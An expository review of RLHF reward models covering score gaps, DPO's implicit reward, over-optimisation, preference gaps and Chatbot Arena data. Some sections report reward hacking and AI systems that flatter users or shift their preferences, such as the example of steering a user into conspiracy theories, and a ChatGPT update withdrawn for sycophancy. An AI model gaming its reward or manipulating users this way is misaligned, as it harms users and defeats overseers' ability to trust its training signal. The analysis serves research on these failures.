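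To score each run, Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 answers to a prompt, kept the one with the highest learned reward and looked up its true reward. They argue that a correct ranking is enough, and for this method, called best-of-n selection, they are right, because the same answer is chosen whether its learned reward is 0.01 or 10 above the next highest. But the test can't show whether a correct ranking is enough for reinforcement learning. They left reinforcement learning out partly because it would have taken too much computing power.

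Order consistency also assumes that there is a true order for the learned reward to match. If majority preferences form a cycle, there is no such order, but best-of-n selection still picks one response as the best.

### When the gaps matter

In the last stage of RLHF, developers usually train the language model to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model's probabilities and the original's. Write π_ref(y) for the probability that the original model writes answer y, and π(y) for the probability that the trained model does. The best trade-off between score and penalty, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is:

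π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Moving a little probability from answer B to answer A changes the average score in proportion to r(A) − r(B), and changes the penalty in proportion to β × [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))]. At the best trade-off these two changes are equal for every pair of answers, and the formula follows from that equality.

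Suppose the original model is equally likely to write each of three poems, and β is 1. If their scores are 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and dividing by their sum gives 9%, 24% and 67%. Raising the top score to 4 leaves the ranking unchanged but has a large effect on the trained model:

| How the developer uses the scores | Lowest-scoring poem | Middle poem | Highest-scoring poem |
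|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two answers, scores 0, 1, 2 or 0, 1, 4 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Penalised training, scores 0, 1, 2 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Penalised training, scores 0, 1, 4 | 2% | 5% | 94% |

With a very small β, the model would write the top poem nearly every time under both sets of scores, so only the top rank would matter. But Rafailov and colleagues explain that developers need the penalty to keep the model near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from writing the same few answers every time.

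When β is 1, the formula multiplies the original model's odds of writing A rather than B by the odds that annotators choose A over B. How much annotators agree therefore determines how far training moves the model. In the earlier medical example, 95% of annotators chose the correctly spelled answer and only 55% noticed the dangerous dose. Training would multiply the odds of correct spelling by 19 and the odds of the safe dose by 1.2. Spelling would change more because training maximises log odds, which measure agreement and not importance.

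Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give another example in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). Suppose people prefer one answer to a good reference answer 99% of the time, and a second answer to the same reference 99.9% of the time. Readers would hardly notice the difference. Yet the gap in log odds is 2.3, so with β at 1, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten. They conclude that "Bradley-Terry rewards don't automatically correspond to utilities".

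Their remedy is to replace each score with the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference. This keeps the ranking but reduces the tenfold increase to about 1%. With the middle poem as the reference, the scores 0, 1 and 4 would lead the model to write the three poems 16%, 29% and 55% of the time, instead of 2%, 5% and 94%. In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, with AI models as judges, training on the transformed scores gave better results than on the raw ones. The transformation follows from the goal of sampling from the original model's answers in proportion to how likely each is to beat the reference. A developer with a different goal would need a different transformation, and the comparisons can't determine which goal is right.

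Maximising an average score also makes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about gambles relevant. Suppose a language model can give a cautious answer that scores 1, or a bold one with an even chance of scoring 0 or the top score. The two options have the same average if the top score is 2, but if it is 4, the bold answer averages 2 and training favours it. Annotators who only compared finished answers never said whether they would accept that risk.

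The gaps between scores also affect how quickly training works. Reinforcement learning moves a model towards answers that score above its average, so if all its likely answers score about the same, it improves slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model as the true reward. For one training reward, they shrank the gaps in the true reward without changing the order, so it still ranked every pair correctly. They also trained five reward models on comparisons, and these ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. Over six passes through the prompts, the true reward rose much more slowly with the shrunken gaps than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models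 raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did.

Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues also found that with longer training, the true reward under a learned reward model levels off sooner and may fall. They prove that a perfectly accurate ranking is always optimal for best-of-n selection, but show that it isn't enough for reinforcement learning.

### DPO's hidden score

DPO has no separate reward model, but the same formula still gives every answer a score. Rearranging the formula for the best penalised policy gives:

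r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

P(A over B) = σ(β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B)))

DPO adjusts the language model until these probabilities fit annotators' choices as well as possible. An answer's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model.

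Under DPO, the size of the majority that prefers an answer therefore directly affects how often the model writes it. Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often and 73% of annotators choose A. An exact fit makes A 2.7 times as likely as B if β is 1, and about 21,000 times as likely if β is 0.1. A developer can't use only the ranking of the answers, because DPO also fits the gaps between their scores.

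The comparisons may also not determine some of the gaps between scores. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* points out that several language models can minimise the DPO loss, but only one of them matches the true reward in the required way. This can happen when comparisons don't link all the answers. If annotators compare A only with B and C only with D, their choices don't determine the gap between A and C.

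### Scores for different prompts

The term β log Z also explains why scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the amount added to a reward depends only on the prompt, the choice probabilities and the best penalised policy don't change. If a developer adds 100 to every recipe's score and leaves the poems' scores alone, the formula gives the same trained model. But a developer who then discards every answer that scores below 2 will keep all the recipes, however bad they are. Wang and colleagues' transformation would go wrong in the same way if it used raw scores, so they measure each score from a reference answer to the same prompt.

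Even the gaps between scores are comparable across prompts only if annotators' choices are equally noisy on every prompt. Developers generally use a single β for all prompts, so a one-point gap between two poems has the same effect on training as a one-point gap between two pieces of medical advice. Noisier choices shrink the gaps, so if annotators find medical advice harder to judge, training will change the model's medical answers less.

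Sun and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts. This improved the results in their simulations, mostly because two answers to the same prompt were often too similar for a comparison to be informative. Such comparisons could also determine how recipes score relative to poems. However, the simulated annotator already had a score for every answer. A person would have to decide whether a poem is better as a poem than a recipe is as a recipe, and the evidence that people construct preferences when asked gives little reason to expect a stable reply.

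### How optimising can make answers worse

Even a well-fitted reward model can steer training towards bad answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the reward model add 100 points by mistake. This hardly affects the average loss, because such an answer appears in only about one comparison in 5,000. It also hardly affects picking the highest-scoring of 10 answers, because the chance that any of them contains the phrase is about 0.1%. That chance rises to about 5% with 500 answers and 99.8% with 60,000, so the answer picked from 60,000 will almost always be one that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

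Researchers call the resulting decline over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for people. Its choices trained smaller reward models, known as proxies, which they then optimised by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gain in gold score followed:

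gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The gain peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, the penalty for drifting from the original model worked much like stopping early, and didn't produce a higher gold score at a given distance.

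More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score each proxy could reach before further selection stopped helping. The gain in that score over the original model grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. The pattern also held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxies about as well, but growth in direct proportion to the number of comparisons clearly didn't fit.

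Over-optimisation isn't inevitable. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true reward can follow four courses as selection gets stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The course depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that selection favours. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that adds the same amount to every true reward is numerically wrong but causes no decline.

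Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out in *Whether or Where?* which scoring errors harm best-of-n selection. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers, about half the winners come from the top 1% by score, so errors at lower scores hardly matter. If the errors are independent of quality and follow a normal distribution, choosing from more answers always helps. If extreme errors are common enough, very high scores stop being evidence of quality, and the selected answers return to average quality as the number of candidates grows. If bad answers have the most variable errors, selection can do worse than picking at random, even when the errors are normally distributed.

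They also tested learned reward models on existing sets of answers in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. Declines were rare and occurred only in coding. These sets had only 32 answers per prompt, so a decline that takes thousands of answers to appear would not have shown up. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, they found a clear decline when one reward model scored answers without seeing the question. The share of correct answers peaked when they picked the highest-scoring of 4 answers, and was six percentage points lower when they picked the highest-scoring of 256.

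The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods, with quality judged by GPT-4, follow the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete, and suggests that it is intrinsic to learning from preferences. But the decline also occurs without pairwise comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the reward came from a written list of criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training score rose to 72%.

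Collecting new comparisons as the model changes helps more. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling, fitting and training, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, especially when each new reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. Every method still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth round, and most were improving only slightly by the third.

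### A wrong estimate or a missing target

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model gives every answer one fixed score, so the simulated annotators have a stable utility function by design. The trained model still gets worse. This shows that optimising a score requires accuracy on unusual answers that the original model seldom writes, whereas a good average fit does not. Over-optimisation is therefore not evidence that people lack utility functions.

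Because of the same design, these experiments can't show what happens when there is no fixed target. With a gold model, more comparisons bring the proxy closer to a fixed target. If annotators' choices depend on the wording of the question or on the other answers they see, the score instead gets closer to a summary of their choices under those conditions. Different conditions would give a different summary, and collecting more data wouldn't show which one to use for training.

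A developer can partly separate the two problems by asking the original annotators the original question about the optimised answers. If the annotators reject answers that the reward model scores highly, the model has predicted their choices wrongly, and new labels can correct it. If they choose those answers and the developer still thinks training went wrong, the developer is objecting to the target. For example, annotators might keep choosing long, confident answers on a quick reading but prefer short ones when they have to act on the advice. The reward model has then predicted their choices correctly, and someone has to decide which preference should count.

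### Preferences that the system can change

So far, we have assumed that the language model's behaviour doesn't affect what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person has a cognitive state, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The AI system's actions can move the person from one state to another, so an action that is bad by the person's current standards may be good by their later ones.

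In their main example, an AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially doesn't want to see them, so he gives the first showing a reward of −100. But that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100. If doing nothing earns 0, always showing him conspiracy theories earns a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two, 100 over three and 800 over ten. A system that maximises the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each step will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it has at least three steps.

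The result depends on which Bob does the judging:

| Whose reward function counts | Best action for the system when Bob starts out uninterested |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | Never show him conspiracy theories |
| Bob's at each moment | Show them, if there are at least three steps |
| Bob's at the end | Show them, even if there is only one step |

Using Bob's initial preferences looks safest only because he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would bring him back to the theories if he later lost interest.

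Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the last row, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. A persuasive answer can therefore earn approval by changing the reader's mind as well as by being useful. They suggest that language models' flattery and hiding of information can be understood this way. They also say RLHF can be seen as short-sighted training, since it usually rewards one answer at a time.

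Assuming a fixed utility function does the most harm when the system can change what people want. If a reward model is wrong about a stable preference, people will reject some of the answers it scores highly, and a new round of labelling can correct it. If the system has changed people's preferences, they will approve of its answers when they label again. Carroll and colleagues note that retraining the reward model may therefore not help, because Bob, once converted, will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories. The reward model could fit people's current preferences perfectly at every stage, and the learned reward could keep rising, while the system did something that Bob would originally have objected to.

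Giving the reward model information about Bob's state would improve its predictions, but it wouldn't settle which version of Bob the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find that each one either allows influence that seems wrong or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person likes at least as much as inaction, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction.

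Their examples are small constructions with chosen numbers, so they prove that a problem can occur but don't show how often it does. Influence also isn't always bad, since people go to teachers and therapists partly in order to change. If the system were introducing Bob to music that he would come to love, the numbers could be exactly the same and many people would approve. So even a developer who knows all the rewards can't always tell from them whether the influence is acceptable.

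### Whether short tasks avoid the problem

A defender can reply that most training gives a language model little opportunity to change anyone. Someone who asks for a translation or a bug fix already knows what they want, and the task ends with the answer. In Bob's case, a system that maximises his reward at each moment has no reason to convert him if it has only one step, because converting him lowers the reward at first and raises it only later. Carroll and colleagues agree that shorter horizons rule out influence that takes many steps and make other influence lose more reward than it gains. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model also doesn't change while the language model trains on it, so the language model can't raise its score during that stage by changing what people want.

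This is a good reply to the worry that a chatbot trained on single answers will learn to reshape its users' tastes over months. It doesn't cover influence within a single answer, such as flattery that influenced the annotators' labels. It is also weaker if a developer trains on whole conversations, or on ratings from users who have been talking to the system for weeks.

Short horizons can also make influence worse. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that can show users clickbait, which gets more clicks today but reduces their trust in the recommendations tomorrow. A system that optimises only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, while one that optimises further ahead will avoid it. They report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

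## What the learned reward can be taken to represent

A reward model gives each answer a single number, called a scalar reward, so it must either rank two answers to a prompt or score them equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's preferences don't always allow this. They object that using a scalar reward assumes people can always weigh their values against one another on a common scale. If people can, their preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options they prefer one or find them equally good. A scalar reward also treats a judgement that someone made at one time, for one purpose, as if it held at other times and for other purposes.

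### Preferences with gaps

In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, with a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not find them equally good. Philosophers test for this by imagining a small improvement to one option, such as slightly higher pay abroad. If the options had been exactly equal, the extra pay would make the person prefer to move, but they may be just as torn as before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap.

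No utility function can represent a gap in a person's preferences. If the person has no preference between staying and moving for lower pay, the two must have the same utility. Moving for higher pay is better than moving for lower pay, so it must have higher utility than both, even though the person doesn't prefer it to staying.

A defender of utility functions can reply that the person has a complete ranking and is merely unsure of it. If the choice is very noisy, slightly better pay might make the person 51% likely to move instead of 50%, which would feel like no change. The boy who couldn't decide between a pony and a bicycle, with or without a bell, may also have had fixed utilities, so indecision alone doesn't prove that preferences have gaps.

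Economists have tried to settle this by giving people other ways to reply, as in two experiments that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) let participants leave a choice between two gambles to chance. As one gamble improves step by step, a person with complete preferences should be indifferent at one step at most, but many participants left the choice to chance at several. Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti (2023) let people decline to rank two gambles. About 40% did so, though not often, and people were less consistent when they had to choose. The gambles paid money, which gives people a common scale for comparing them. Gaps in preferences may be more common when honesty competes with kindness, which experiments on gambles can't test.

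### What forced choices and discarded ties hide

An annotator who can't rank two answers, but has to pick one, produces the same label as an annotator with a firm preference. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to allow four replies: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Each option has a separate utility for each quality, such as the speed and safety of a self-driving car. For two qualities, the probability of each reply is proportional to its weight:

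- first is better: e^(S/2)
- second is better: e^(−S/2)
- equal: e^α
- incomparable: e^(γD/√2 + β)

S is the first option's advantage in speed plus its advantage in safety, and D is the size of the difference between those two advantages. The other letters describe the annotator's habits. With α and γ at 1 and β at 0, the model gives:

| First drive compared with the second | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
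|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points better on speed and safety | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| The same on both | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 points faster, 3 points less safe | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |

The odds of "first is better" against "second is better" are e^(S/2) / e^(−S/2) = e^S. If a developer keeps only these two replies, the data fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and each drive's score is its speed utility plus its safety utility. Two identical drives look the same in these data as two drives where one's speed advantage equals the other's safety advantage, since both pairs split 50–50. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that annotators could rank the options.

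Gaps in people's preferences can also show up in their choices, depending on how they choose when they have no preference. Suppose annotators toss a coin whenever they can't compare two options. They choose moving for higher pay over moving for lower pay 95% of the time, but split evenly when either is compared with staying. These choices break the cycle condition, so no scores can match them.

Drago and colleagues note that developers commonly discard comparisons that an annotator can't make, as Christiano and colleagues did, and treat the inability to compare as the annotator's failure. They side with the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that a rational person may be unable to choose. But they also prove that when there are two or more qualities, no model that handles all four replies sensibly has a convex loss, so training can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one.

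Ties are common in real votes, making up 31% of the Chatbot Arena contests that Xing analysed. The site offers separate buttons for a tie and for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad" in a larger log of about 1.8 million votes. Voters have no button for answers they can't compare, so some may use one of those two buttons instead.

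Xing dropped the ties, while the site's own ranking counts each one as both a win and a loss (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, 2025). If 31% of votes on a pair are ties and the rest split 60 to 40, dropping the ties gives a score gap of 0.41, and counting them as half a win for each side gives 0.28. Neither method distinguishes ties between equally good answers from ties between answers that are good in different ways.

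Many ties probably mean that the answers were close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that pairs of models tied less often the further apart they were in the remaining votes (a correlation of −0.58). *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that voters called a tie in 44% of contests between versions of the same model, against 35% for unrelated models. When voters did choose between related models, their votes were more lopsided than the scores predicted. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of decisive votes against its smaller version, although the two models' results against others implied 60.3%. This matches the example of the two bicycles, where a small difference decides between near-copies. The 35% tie rate for unrelated models is harder to interpret because their answers can differ in many ways at once.

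### Judgements at different times

Chen and colleagues also found that judgements of the same models became harsher over time. In 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher too, so new voters can't account for the whole change.

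The comparisons were much steadier. During 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). This supports the defence, since it suggests that comparisons can stay stable through a change in standards that would distort ratings. But the share is an average over many people and prompts, so changes in individual preferences may have cancelled out.

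If people's satisfaction with every answer falls by the same amount, the gaps between answers stay the same, and so do the learned scores. A developer who took the learned reward as a measure of how satisfied people are would therefore miss the change that Chen and colleagues found.

### Good of its kind

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that the objection is weaker against RLHF as developers usually practise it. Annotators judge what philosophers call goodness of a kind, such as how well an answer follows the instructions or a robot achieves its goal, and are seldom asked what they want all things considered. Someone who dislikes poetry can still say which of two poems about a goldfish is more optimistic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF in effect trains systems to meet standards for a task or role, and that describing it as matching anyone's preferences is misleading.

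They also accept that a scalar reward can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade values off. Their examples are buying groceries, planning a trip and solving maths homework, where people can usually decide how much to pay for better quality, or how much extra explanation to read.

The philosopher Ruth Chang draws a distinction that helps explain why this can work. Two values are incommensurable if they share no scale, but options that involve them may still be comparable by some further standard, which she calls a covering consideration. A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, applies this to a chatbot asked how to build a bomb. Helpfulness and harmlessness may have no common unit, but refusing is still better than explaining if the standard is benefit to humanity. The post recommends asking annotators to compare answers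 by such a standard, instead of scoring each value separately and adding the scores. One commenter objected that developers have no measure of what is "beneficial for humanity". Annotators would have to work this out, and they might find gaps there too.

Narrow judgements also can't simply be combined into a general one. A reward model's score can depend on what the user asked for, but scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that maximises the sum of such scores over a long conversation would be rewarded for steering the user towards requests that earn high scores. If recipes score higher than advice about grief, the system can raise its total by changing the subject from grief to food.

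### Five readings of the score

Whether a learned reward is accurate depends on what someone claims it represents. The claims below run from the weakest to the strongest:

| What the score represents | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|
| The labels that one labelling procedure would produce | Accuracy and calibration on new comparisons collected in the same way |
| Judgements of a specified quality, such as factual accuracy | Agreement with independent checks of that quality, on retests and across wordings |
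| The output of a rule for combining many people's choices | Records of who chose, which pairs they saw and how lasting their disagreements were |
| One person's utility | That person's replies on retests, in other wordings and in other formats |
| Human values | Success on new tasks, and people's agreement after reflection |

**Labels under one procedure.** *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human votes, after removing ties:

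| Type of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Guessing would score 50%, and with 195 pairs the public model's result on coding is barely distinguishable from that. If about 16% of human labels are wrong, as agreement in OpenAI's project suggested, a perfect predictor would match only about 84% of them. The proprietary model is therefore a useful predictor on most prompts, though it could probably be better. Leaving out ties makes the task easier, because many ties are close cases.

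A developer needs to measure calibration to know whether the gaps between rewards are the right size, because accuracy doesn't show this. When a calibrated model predicts that an answer will win a 70% majority, the answer wins about 70% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models with higher benchmark accuracy tended to be better calibrated, but the correlation was imperfect. The paper also distinguishes weaker and stronger kinds of calibration. Suppose a model predicts 70% majorities for a hundred pairs of poems and a hundred pairs of medical answers, but the true figures are 60% for the poems and 80% for the medical answers. The model is wrong about both groups, but it passes a test that pools them because the average is 70%.

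Bakshi and colleagues found a similar problem in Chatbot Arena's scores. On votes not used to fit the scores, the predicted odds between related models were about 9% too close to even. They hypothesize that reward models might have the same problem, since training data often pairs two answers from one language model.

**Judgements of a specified quality.** This is a stronger claim, because annotators could label consistently while judging something other than what the developer asked about. Most of the evidence comes from reward-model benchmarks. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask a reward model to find the one acceptable answer among four. They mainly test correctness rather than human preference, because they consider it subjective which preferences a reward model should promote. A high score is therefore evidence that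 a reward model tracks particular qualities, but only indirect evidence of what people prefer.

The best reward model in the 2025 results averaged 84.1%, but its scores varied widely by quality. It scored 98.4% at spotting answers that stayed on topic, 96.7% on safety, 84.6% on factual accuracy and 77.6% on maths. On precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", it scored only 66.3%, still the highest among the leading models. Following instructions is a standard example of a narrow quality that a single score should be able to represent, and a program can check whether an answer follows these particular instructions. The low score therefore reflects a failure to measure the quality and doesn't necessarily involve gaps in people's values.

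One part of the benchmark tests how reward models score equally good answers, such as "red" and "green" when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. The leading reward models scored between 67% and 91% on this part. But it tests only indifference, not the conflict people may feel when choosing between values such as freedom and security.

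There is less evidence on retests and wording, and the small studies described earlier found that people's own replies often changed. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether 24 reward models rank answers the same way when the user's prompt is paraphrased. It treats this as separate from accuracy, because a reward model can identify the best answer every time and still rank the others differently from one paraphrase to the next. This test is useful, but it doesn't show what would have changed if the developer had asked annotators a different question.

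A single score also has to combine several qualities. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models on six dimensions of preference and found that they often struggled to capture more than one. The claim is therefore most plausible for a quality that a developer has defined and tested separately. Asking annotators to judge "overall quality" leaves the weighting to them. Two reward models with the same average can also weight the qualities differently.

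The learned reward can be taken to represent the output of an aggregation rule. The proof that an ideal fit follows the Borda count supports this interpretation without requiring individuals to have stable preferences. To apply the interpretation to an actual reward model, a developer would need to know which pairs the annotators saw and how far the network departs from the ideal fit, and benchmark accuracy doesn't show either.

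Even a known rule may not serve everyone's interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that gives conditions under which an AI system's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. Every person and the system must obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, everyone must have the same beliefs, and the system must prefer whatever everyone prefers. Reward models have no such guarantee, and the fit can even overrule a unanimous preference, as the example of length and accuracy showed.

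The question people are asked matters as much as the rule for combining their answers. In another example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting these replies may be a good way to learn what users would enjoy, but it is a poor way to decide whether developers should build the model, because it leaves out the copyright holders' claims and the users' own views about what is fair.

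**One person's utility.** Most reward models can't represent this, because they learn from many people and have no input for who is asking. Personalised reward models try to fix that, but the evidence for them is weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checked whether reward models that ranked higher on its test also gave better results in use. The rank correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.26 when the reward models were used to pick the best of several answers and 0.37 when they were used to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Two other personalised benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. All of these figures are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the researchers had compared only six reward models, and with six models chance could easily produce them.

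More data from one person would help predict their choices but wouldn't be enough to establish a utility function. Preference reversals would remain a problem, and if their preferences also have gaps, there is no complete ranking to recover. A personal score could still be a good approximation for a narrow task, such as when someone consistently prefers short answers to coding questions.

**Human values.** Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong starting point for representing human values. They call preference a "thin" concept, because it records that one option is better without describing what makes it better. Honesty, beauty and health are "thick" concepts, which describe something as well as evaluate it. They propose modelling a decision in three steps: a person judges the options by each value separately, weighs those values against one another where possible, and then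 decides. A comparison records only the decision. Two annotators may choose the same answer, one for its honesty and the other for its warmth, and then choose differently on the next prompt.

Evidence of transfer to new tasks doesn't yet support the claim either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined five reward models that scored between 83.2% and 95.0% on the original RewardBench, along with a wider pool of 27 models. It concluded that a strong benchmark result doesn't guarantee less social bias. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark correlated well with success at picking the best of several answers, but predicted reinforcement learning performance less reliably. A reward model could do much worse when it came from a different model family than the language model being trained.

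Poor results after training don't by themselves prove that a score is wrong. Razin and colleagues showed that a language model can learn slowly even from a perfectly accurate ranking, and *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that a perfect reward model can't supply knowledge that a language model lacks. Good results aren't enough to show that a score is right, either, unless someone has first said which values it is meant to capture. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most of them use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define.

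### What developers claim

Developers' technical papers mostly make modest claims. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed reward modelling as a general approach to alignment and called it "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" (quoted by Lambert and colleagues), as long as people supply enough feedback. That description is reasonable for the software, which can fit anyone's labels, but not for the trained reward model, because the choice of annotators, questions and aggregation rule affects whose judgements count and how much.

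Ouyang and colleagues made a more careful claim in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper. They said they had aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers, and explicitly not to broader human values. They added that these people weren't necessarily the right source of preferences. This description stays close to the evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change only the word "preferences", because the annotators judged answers by written instructions rather than saying what they wanted for themselves.

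Other developers describe the score as a measure of quality. For its 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit, so the scores summarise whatever the annotators took those words to mean. Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in its Llama 2 paper (2023). Malik and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, write that a reward model outputs a number "proportional to (some aspects of) the quality" of a text. The qualification in brackets is sensible, but "proportional" is too strong because the scores have no natural zero.

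In May 2025, after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered users, OpenAI explained that it combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI said a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. On this account, user approval is one of several inputs, and OpenAI has to decide how much weight to give it.

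Companies can make much stronger claims to customers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports that companies market "value-aligned" products to governments. It says the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because the company claimed that its method, Constitutional AI, is value-aligned. It also says that nobody had independently evaluated this claim. Constitutional AI trains a model on AI judgements of how well answers follow written principles. An evaluator could test whether the model follows those principles, but calling them human values would also require showing that the people affected accept them.
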